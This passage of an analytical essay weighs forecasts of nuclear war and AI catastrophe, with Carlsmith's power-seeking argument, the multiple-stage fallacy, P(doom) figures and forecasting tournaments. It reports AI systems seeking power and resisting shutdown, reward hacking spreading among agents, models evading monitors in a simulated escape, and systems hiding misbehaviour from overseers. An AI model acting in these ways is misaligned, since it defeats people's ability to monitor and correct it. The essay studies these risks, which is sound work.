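The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence about Hellman's numbers. If the yearly risk since 1960 had been 0.02%, the low end of his range, the chance of avoiding a full-scale war for the 66 years to 2026 would have been 99%. At 0.5%, the high end, it would have been 72%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, which only slightly favors the low end.

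Higher estimates of the risk of nuclear war are easier to test. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) said that the world was playing Russian roulette once for every year the war in Ukraine continued. With six chambers, that would mean a 17% risk each year, though Hellman may not have intended the image so literally. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%. The chance of the war's first four years passing without a full-scale nuclear war, as they did, was 48% at 17% a year and 99% at 0.35% a year. The evidence therefore favours the lower figure by about two to one, and every further year of war without a nuclear exchange would favour it more.

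Critics still rarely describe nuclear forecasts as theology, with good reason. The technology already exists: two bombs destroyed cities in 1945, and several governments keep thousands more. The early steps in the chain have happened, and historians can read the orders and minutes. The forecasters mostly give low probabilities and admit their uncertainty. Hellman called his analysis preliminary and asked other scientists to do it properly. He wanted an alarm raised only if their results justified it.

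These are reasons to take the scenario seriously, but they do not support the numbers attached to the last two links. Nobody has observed how often a major crisis between nuclear powers turns nuclear, or how often a first strike leads to full-scale war. Those probabilities are as untested as many that critics dismiss as theology in other fields. Critics may be more lenient here partly because generals and presidents have discussed nuclear war for decades, but that attention does not make a 10% estimate more accurate. The field's account of how a war could start rests on so much evidence that it is fair to exempt the field from the charge of theology, but not every probability its experts produce deserves the same exemption. It would also be unfair to condemn another forecast merely because one of its links is a guess.

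## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI: multiplying judgments

Each of the six probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a judgment. Hellman could count crises over Cuba for the early links of his chain, but nobody had built the machines that Carlsmith's argument describes, so there were no past cases to count. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from AI, and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic.

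Carlsmith worries that because power is useful for almost any goal, a capable AI system whose goals differ from its makers' would have a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop people from switching it off. Unlike spilled radioactive material, which is also hard to clean up, a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it.

### Six premises and their product

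The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise (by 2070, supposing the earlier ones are true) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
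| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
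| Catastrophe: this drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number briefly. He put alignment difficulty at 40% because training systems not to seek power might work fairly well, and because companies have reasons to avoid using systems they can't trust. He also put the disempowerment step at 40%, since a trillion dollars in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far less severe than humanity permanently losing control.

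Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the 5% estimate. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspected that such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% each would have been enough to bring the total above 10%.

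The argument is easier to prove wrong than its subject might suggest. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, and the damage premise states the damage in dollars.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews, and twelve reviewers gave public estimates. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, with a median just under 3%. The table compares Carlsmith with five of them: Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*; the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad; and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance.

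| Premise | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Carlsmith | Wallace | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 77% | 65% | 65% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 75% | 40% | 30% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Damage | 90% | 90% | 65% | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 95% | no figure | 75% | 98% |
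| Overall | 65% | 30% | 5% | 2% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad gave nearly the same probability for feasibility and the same one for catastrophe, but the products of all their probabilities differ by a factor of about two million. Their disagreements about alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone account for a factor of more than 140,000. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

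Moderate disagreements on individual steps can also multiply into a large one. Lifland and Garfinkel differed by at most a factor of five on each step, but Lifland's overall probability is 74 times Garfinkel's.

In 2023 a group of superforecasters also went through the premises. They were more worried than Carlsmith about feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty, and much less worried about the rest, giving only 25% for damage and 5% for disempowerment. Their overall estimate was 1%, but their six figures multiply to 0.2%. The two differ because multiplying the typical answer to each question need not give the typical overall estimate. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he distrusted the multiplication and gave 65% overall.

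### The multiple-stage fallacy

The case for distrusting multiplying judgments in this way comes from a 2016 Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and put the total at 2%. By the time of the post, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

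Yudkowsky named the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy" and described three errors that usually go into it:

- People don't raise the later probabilities enough when they suppose that the earlier steps have happened.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

The error about conditioning is easy to underestimate. Suppose that six steps towards a disaster all depend on how competent governments are. Each step has a 20% chance if governments are competent and an 80% chance if they are incompetent, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, governments are probably incompetent, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. Once the first two have happened,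 the third has a 76% chance, and the later steps are close to 80%. The correct product is 13%, about eight times the naive one. Rasmussen's team faced the same problem when one cause could disable several safeguards.

Trump's nomination is only one case, and traders in 2016 knew much more than that he had passed four stages. The post also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that people frozen after death can ever be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought only one was likely, and that he wanted to see more examples before anybody called the method a fallacy. His reply seems fair, because although the errors are real, people can multiply steps without making them.

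Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the accusation against Carlsmith directly in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step roughly 50%, which yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares's own estimate was 77%, from three steps of 85%, 95% and 95%. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, and took the drop as a sign that the fallacy was affecting him too.

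### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith had listed these biases in the report and tried to test for them. A version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gave about 5%. If the number of steps had determined the result, halving it should have raised the product a lot. But the agreement is weak evidence, since he already knew the six-step result and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent.

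His better reply is that some outcomes do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply. Stating an argument in fewer steps doesn't remove the others, and it can hide them. Someone asked only whether AI will take over by 2070 may never consider whether a system that does a trillion dollars of damage could go on to defeat everyone. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts in Istanbul erred in this direction when they rated a two-step story as more likely than one of its steps.

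Where the steps share a cause, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise. In the example about governments, the forecaster should first ask how competent they are, then work out the chain for each answer. He found few such causes in his own argument. For instance, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. But he told Soares he was considering raising the disempowerment figure, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be much closer to losing control than he had allowed. Soares thought the gap between that much damage and losing control was very small, so humanity would be unlikely to get a smaller disaster as a warning.

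Carlsmith called his product a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for other routes. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes inflates the total, the reverse of Yudkowsky's complaint. A forecaster who names ten independent routes to disaster, and gives each 10% because anything lower sounds overconfident, ends up with a total of 65%.

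### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity might come through. They describe four main survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
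- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the three philosophers multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous stories have failed. An optimist who gives every story a 90% chance of success gets a 0.01% chance of destruction, a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%, and someone who gives each 50% gets 6.25%. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, with chances of success of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, gets 21.6%.

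These results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They also mistakenly say that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is only about three times as high, and 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction.

Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof onto people who dismiss the risk, which is partly fair. A person who calls Carlsmith's chain speculative is relying on at least one survival story, which may be just as speculative. A worldwide ban on AI research, for example, would have to hold for thousands of years, even though each country could gain by breaking it. But the new framing adds no evidence, and the choice of steps still affects the answer. They mention other ways to survive, such as hostile AI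 systems keeping one another in check. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the 6.25% estimate to about 3%.

The effect of framing is clearest if every step has the same 50% chance:

| Assumption | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Six things must go wrong for a disaster | 1.6% |
| Four safeguards must all fail | 6.25% |
| Three things must go wrong for a disaster | 12.5% |
| Three things must go right for survival | 87.5% |
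| Six things must go right for survival | 98.4% |

Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in terms of survival and gets a 95% chance, but it keeps the same logic, in which any one piece of good news is enough. Soares replied with a version in which survival needs several pieces of good news at once. Humanity must get at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem must turn out to be pretty easy (75%), and researchers must address it seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offered these numbers only as an illustration.

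Carlsmith questioned whether survival needs all three. If humanity would certainly survive with all three and would still have an even chance with one or more missing, the probability of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. Each "must" in the table is a claim that something is necessary, and most of the difference between 1.6% and 98.4% comes from these claims rather than from the 50%. A forecaster therefore has to defend the list of requirements as carefully as the numbers.

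### When each link is itself uncertain

So far every link has had a single number. In an essay for a 2022 contest, the health economist Bates asked what happens when people are very unsure of those numbers.

If each link in a two-link chain has a true chance of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely, then the four equally likely values for the whole chain are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean is 25%, but the median is 9%, and the true figure is below the mean three times out of four. One low link is enough to make the product small. With six such links, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. More than half of that mean comes from the one case in 64 in which all six links are high.

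For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using premises close to Carlsmith's but assuming that somebody builds the AI. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer to each question separately and multiplied the answers together. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while roughly one in twenty gave 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives tiny probabilities far more influence than an ordinary mean.

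Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that funders should try to find out whether we do. The advice to study the most uncertain links is sound, but the 1.6% is harder to defend as the probability of disaster. Someone betting on the two-link chain should use the mean of 25%, because the fourth case is as likely as each of the others. A decision about AI risk is the same kind of bet, so it should use the ordinary mean of Bates's simulations, which was about 9.6%.

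Mixing different people's answers causes a second problem. Someone who is gloomy about alignment is often gloomy about disempowerment as well, and shuffling the answers breaks up these combinations. In the six-link example, suppose that one respondent says 90% throughout and another says 10% throughout. Their totals are 53% and one in a million, which average 27%. After shuffling, the average is 1.6%. The effect in Bates's survey was smaller but still considerable:

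| Type of average | Answers shuffled | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Disagreement among 42 volunteers is also a doubtful measure of how uncertain anyone should be, because a widely shared mistake would not show up in the spread of their answers.

### What has happened to the premises

Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to feasibility by 2070, and much of that premise has come true by December 2026. AI outperforms the best humans at some kinds of research. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The incentive to build agents is also clear. Carlsmith's main doubt was that tools that don't make their own plans might be good enough, but companies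 now sell agents that complete software projects lasting a day or more. It is less clear how well these agents understand the uses of power.

These changes have made parts of a year-old sceptical paper out of date. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the evidence up to November 2025 with an older chain of argument, in which AI improves itself until it becomes superintelligent and its goals prove lethal. He found no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. He called current models narrow and wrote that people had devised every major advance in their design.

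"Narrow" no longer describes AI systems that settle famous problems in mathematics and write most of the leading laboratories' code. El Louadi's claim that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating itself is also outdated. METR (November 2026), an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. AI agents are also devising some of the new methods. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the agents' best methods for reducing faults such as deception in small models beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

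Some of Carlsmith's other findings still stand. AI helps people improve AI, but no system has continued the process without them. No lethal misalignment has occurred. The evidence on strategic awareness is mixed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that recent models more often evaded a monitor of their actions when testers told them to escape a weak simulated enclosure. This shows some of the ability Carlsmith described, but not a desire to use it.

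El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for most of that time no machine could do AI research, so both believers and sceptics expected no explosion. His other evidence of diminishing returns was that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Those gains had to shrink as the models approached full marks.

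If feasibility and incentives are now certain and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his product rises from 5% to almost 10%. Wallace's rises from 2% to 21%, because his doubts were mostly about feasibility. Thorstad's remains below one in 600,000. The other numbers probably should change, since there is less time to solve alignment if advanced AI arrives early. Still, the evidence so far has mostly concerned feasibility and incentives, and has done little to settle the disagreement about alignment and disempowerment that accounts for most of the gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad.

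Evidence on those links could come from Carlsmith's "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie, break out of containment or tamper with their rewards. He expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar failure, and experiments have produced some. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

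Carlsmith also warned that more capable systems might show less misbehaviour because they are better at predicting what people will detect. This is plausible, but it could make the argument untestable if a forecaster counted both misbehaviour and good behaviour as signs of danger. Suppose the chance of serious incidents in the next ten years is 60% if alignment is hard, allowing for concealment, and 30% if it isn't. Starting from Carlsmith's 40%, incidents would raise the probability that alignment is hard to 57%, and a quiet decade would lower it to 28%. If a forecaster thinks concealment makes a quiet decade just as likely either way, neither outcome should change that probability.

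## More than 10 percent: probabilities of extinction stated without a chain

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger gave a single probability, whereas Carlsmith had given six that critics could dispute.

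Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk but worries about later systems that improve themselves. Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who founded a nonprofit for alignment research, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

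If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, twice the top of Hellman's range for a nuclear war that starts over Cuba. Hubinger named an event and a deadline but didn't publish the steps leading to the event, so a reader who disagrees with him can't tell whether they disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether anyone can align it, or what it would do if nobody could.

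### "A hunch with a percent sign"

In the AI industry, P(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody measured or calculated anything, so readers can rely only on the speaker's reputation. The figures she lists range from above zero for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for Yudkowsky. She gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written about "the end of the decade", but Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

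In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to estimate the probability. Harford's best example is a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even with an accurate forecast, they would not have known that customers would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, we could know P(doom) accurately and still not know which disaster to prepare for.

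Both writers also think talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers, such as AI scams or another pandemic. That may be so, but neither this nor Shendruk's suspicion that somebody profits from the hype shows that 10% is too high. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

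Shendruk goes too far when she calls the prediction meaningless. Without the 10%, "AI could kill all humans" might mean only that nothing we know rules it out. Readers can tell from the number that Hubinger means something much stronger. The number is good evidence of what he believes, but whether it is also evidence about AI depends on how he arrived at it.

### Three ways to justify a probability

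In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against relying on these figures. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events. They don't mind companies using such forecasts, but they object to governments restricting what people do because of a number that nobody can justify to those affected. A forecaster could try to justify such a number with past frequencies, a theory that yields a probability, or personal judgment.

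Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents, and a different choice of records might change the estimate by 20%. For AI extinction, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They concede that forecasting AI extinction differs from other forecasting only in degree. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still look at other countries that had withdrawn from international agreements.

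Asteroid risk shows how a theory can help in estimating a probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are attempts to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need, usually by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones used for asteroids. The calculation also doesn't cover loss of control.

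A newer project uses part of the asteroid method. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, is helping to run the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, the systems put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People will at least be able to check the forecasts of small losses. The same physics governs small and large asteroids, but nobody knows of a similar law connecting an accident that kills a thousand people to one that kills everybody.

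The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who relies on judgment still needs evidence but doesn't show it. They read the explanations that forecasters wrote for a large tournament in 2022 and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

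### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record isn't enough reason to trust a probability that a forecaster can't explain. If someone who predicts elections well announces that aliens will land within a year, they say, nobody should believe it. They also argue that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters for overestimating the probability of rare events.

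Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The two forecasters' scores differ only on very rare events, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a tester would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the tester would need about a trillion.

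Those totals depend on comparing overall scores, but a tester could look only at the events to which the cautious forecaster gave 1%. In the thought experiment, the true probabilities of these events average 0.5%. About ten out of 2,000 would therefore happen, while the forecaster expected twenty. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of error undetectable. But nobody has 2,000 settled questions about disasters that resemble an AI takeover, so their conclusion still applies to Hubinger's figure.

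They also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some may give a high P(doom) to show commitment to the cause. That worry is fair, but their other reason is weaker. They think unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the score rewards reporting the mean of the range. As with Bates's simulations, the mean is the right number for a decision, so reporting it is not a bias.

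### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader who commented on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that a good policy should also work if the risk is high.

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject each proposal. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and cut the risk of a disaster by a tenth, and the government values the disaster's damage at $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%, because a tenth of 0.5% of $100 trillion is $50 billion. A government that accepts the other figures and rejects the rule on cost is acting as if the chance were below 0.5%, even if it never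 states a probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't avoid numbers entirely either. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That puts their limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

Their best answer is that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof, because a state needs better reasons to restrict people than to leave them alone. This principle is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against funding safety research, which restricts nobody. The people a company puts at risk haven't agreed to that either. Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting AI could increase the danger, which is another forecast that needs evidence. If it did, the rule in the example wouldn't be worth adopting at any price.

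Their warning about unlimited stakes is more convincing. Some people count every future life that extinction would prevent. For them, even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs every other concern, as in Pascal's wager, so the estimate hardly matters. When the stakes are limited, the estimate can decide the question, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave estimates both above and below the 0.5% in the example.

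### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to change each other's minds, with prize money for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored for decades, the organisers also paid participants for correctly predicting each other's answers.

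| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies in a catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

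Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

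Some participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which feedback often took more than a week. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Arguing through comment threads is hard, so the tournament may be a poor test of whether evidence could settle the disagreement.

The specialists were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may matter even more. When the organisers surveyed the public separately, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, which may explain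 part of the gap. Specialists who had already thought about the subject were probably less easily swayed, but the organisers had not tested this when they published.

### The first answers arrive

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

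| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent. Faster overall progress in AI could explain all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

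Specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

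The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, so the forecasters' records on these questions don't show whom to trust in the dispute over extinction.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys include many more experts but give each of them much less time to think. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, raised by a minority of very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*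 (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Alexander reports that more than half gave answers in that range in the next round, which surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024.

These results show that Hubinger's level of concern is common in his field, but the researchers were estimating a different event. The question they answered had no deadline, and it also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Someone could answer 10% to that question and still think the chance of AI killing everybody by 2036 is well below 1%.

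Narayanan and Kapoor add that worried researchers may be more likely to answer such a survey. In an extreme case of self-selection, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. Researchers who answer a general survey about AI are much less self-selected, so any distortion in their answers is probably smaller.

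The researchers have a poor record of forecasting progress in AI itself. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

### What follows from being too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Todd himself was too cautious, though critics had accused him of falling for hype when he argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath,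 a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who used the tournament's numbers at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. For the speed of AI progress, that advice has turned out badly. To see what it means for extinction, it helps to split the estimate in two:

P(extinction) = P(AI becomes powerful enough) × P(extinction, if it does)

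Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave 20% to the first part and 2% to the second, for an overall probability of 0.4%, while a specialist gave 60% and 5%, for 3%. If both now become certain that such AI is coming, their overall probabilities rise to 2% and 5%. The superforecaster's estimate has grown fivefold, and the specialist's is now 2.5 times the superforecaster's, down from 7.5 times. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and it can't be settled by mathematics scores. Even someone certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 would have to give the second part more than 10% to reach Hubinger's figure.

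As with Carlsmith's later premises, faster progress could raise the second part too. But a forecaster who was wrong about AI's test scores isn't necessarily wrong about its consequences. Over the same 18 months, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment. Those effects may just be delayed. Still, AI's abilities grew faster than forecasters expected while its measurable economic effects did not, so a forecast of extinction needs separate evidence that greater ability would lead to harm.

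The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he has, that would be further evidence that the specialists were better at predicting the first part of the product.

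## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the charge that a forecast cannot be tested

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic than Hubinger. They explain why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Two months after the book appeared, the founders of an AI company replied that its method was closer to theology than to science.

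### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Developers of a modern AI system choose a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can't tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a system trained towards a goal instead acquires some stand-in that earned high scores during training. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants and so gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

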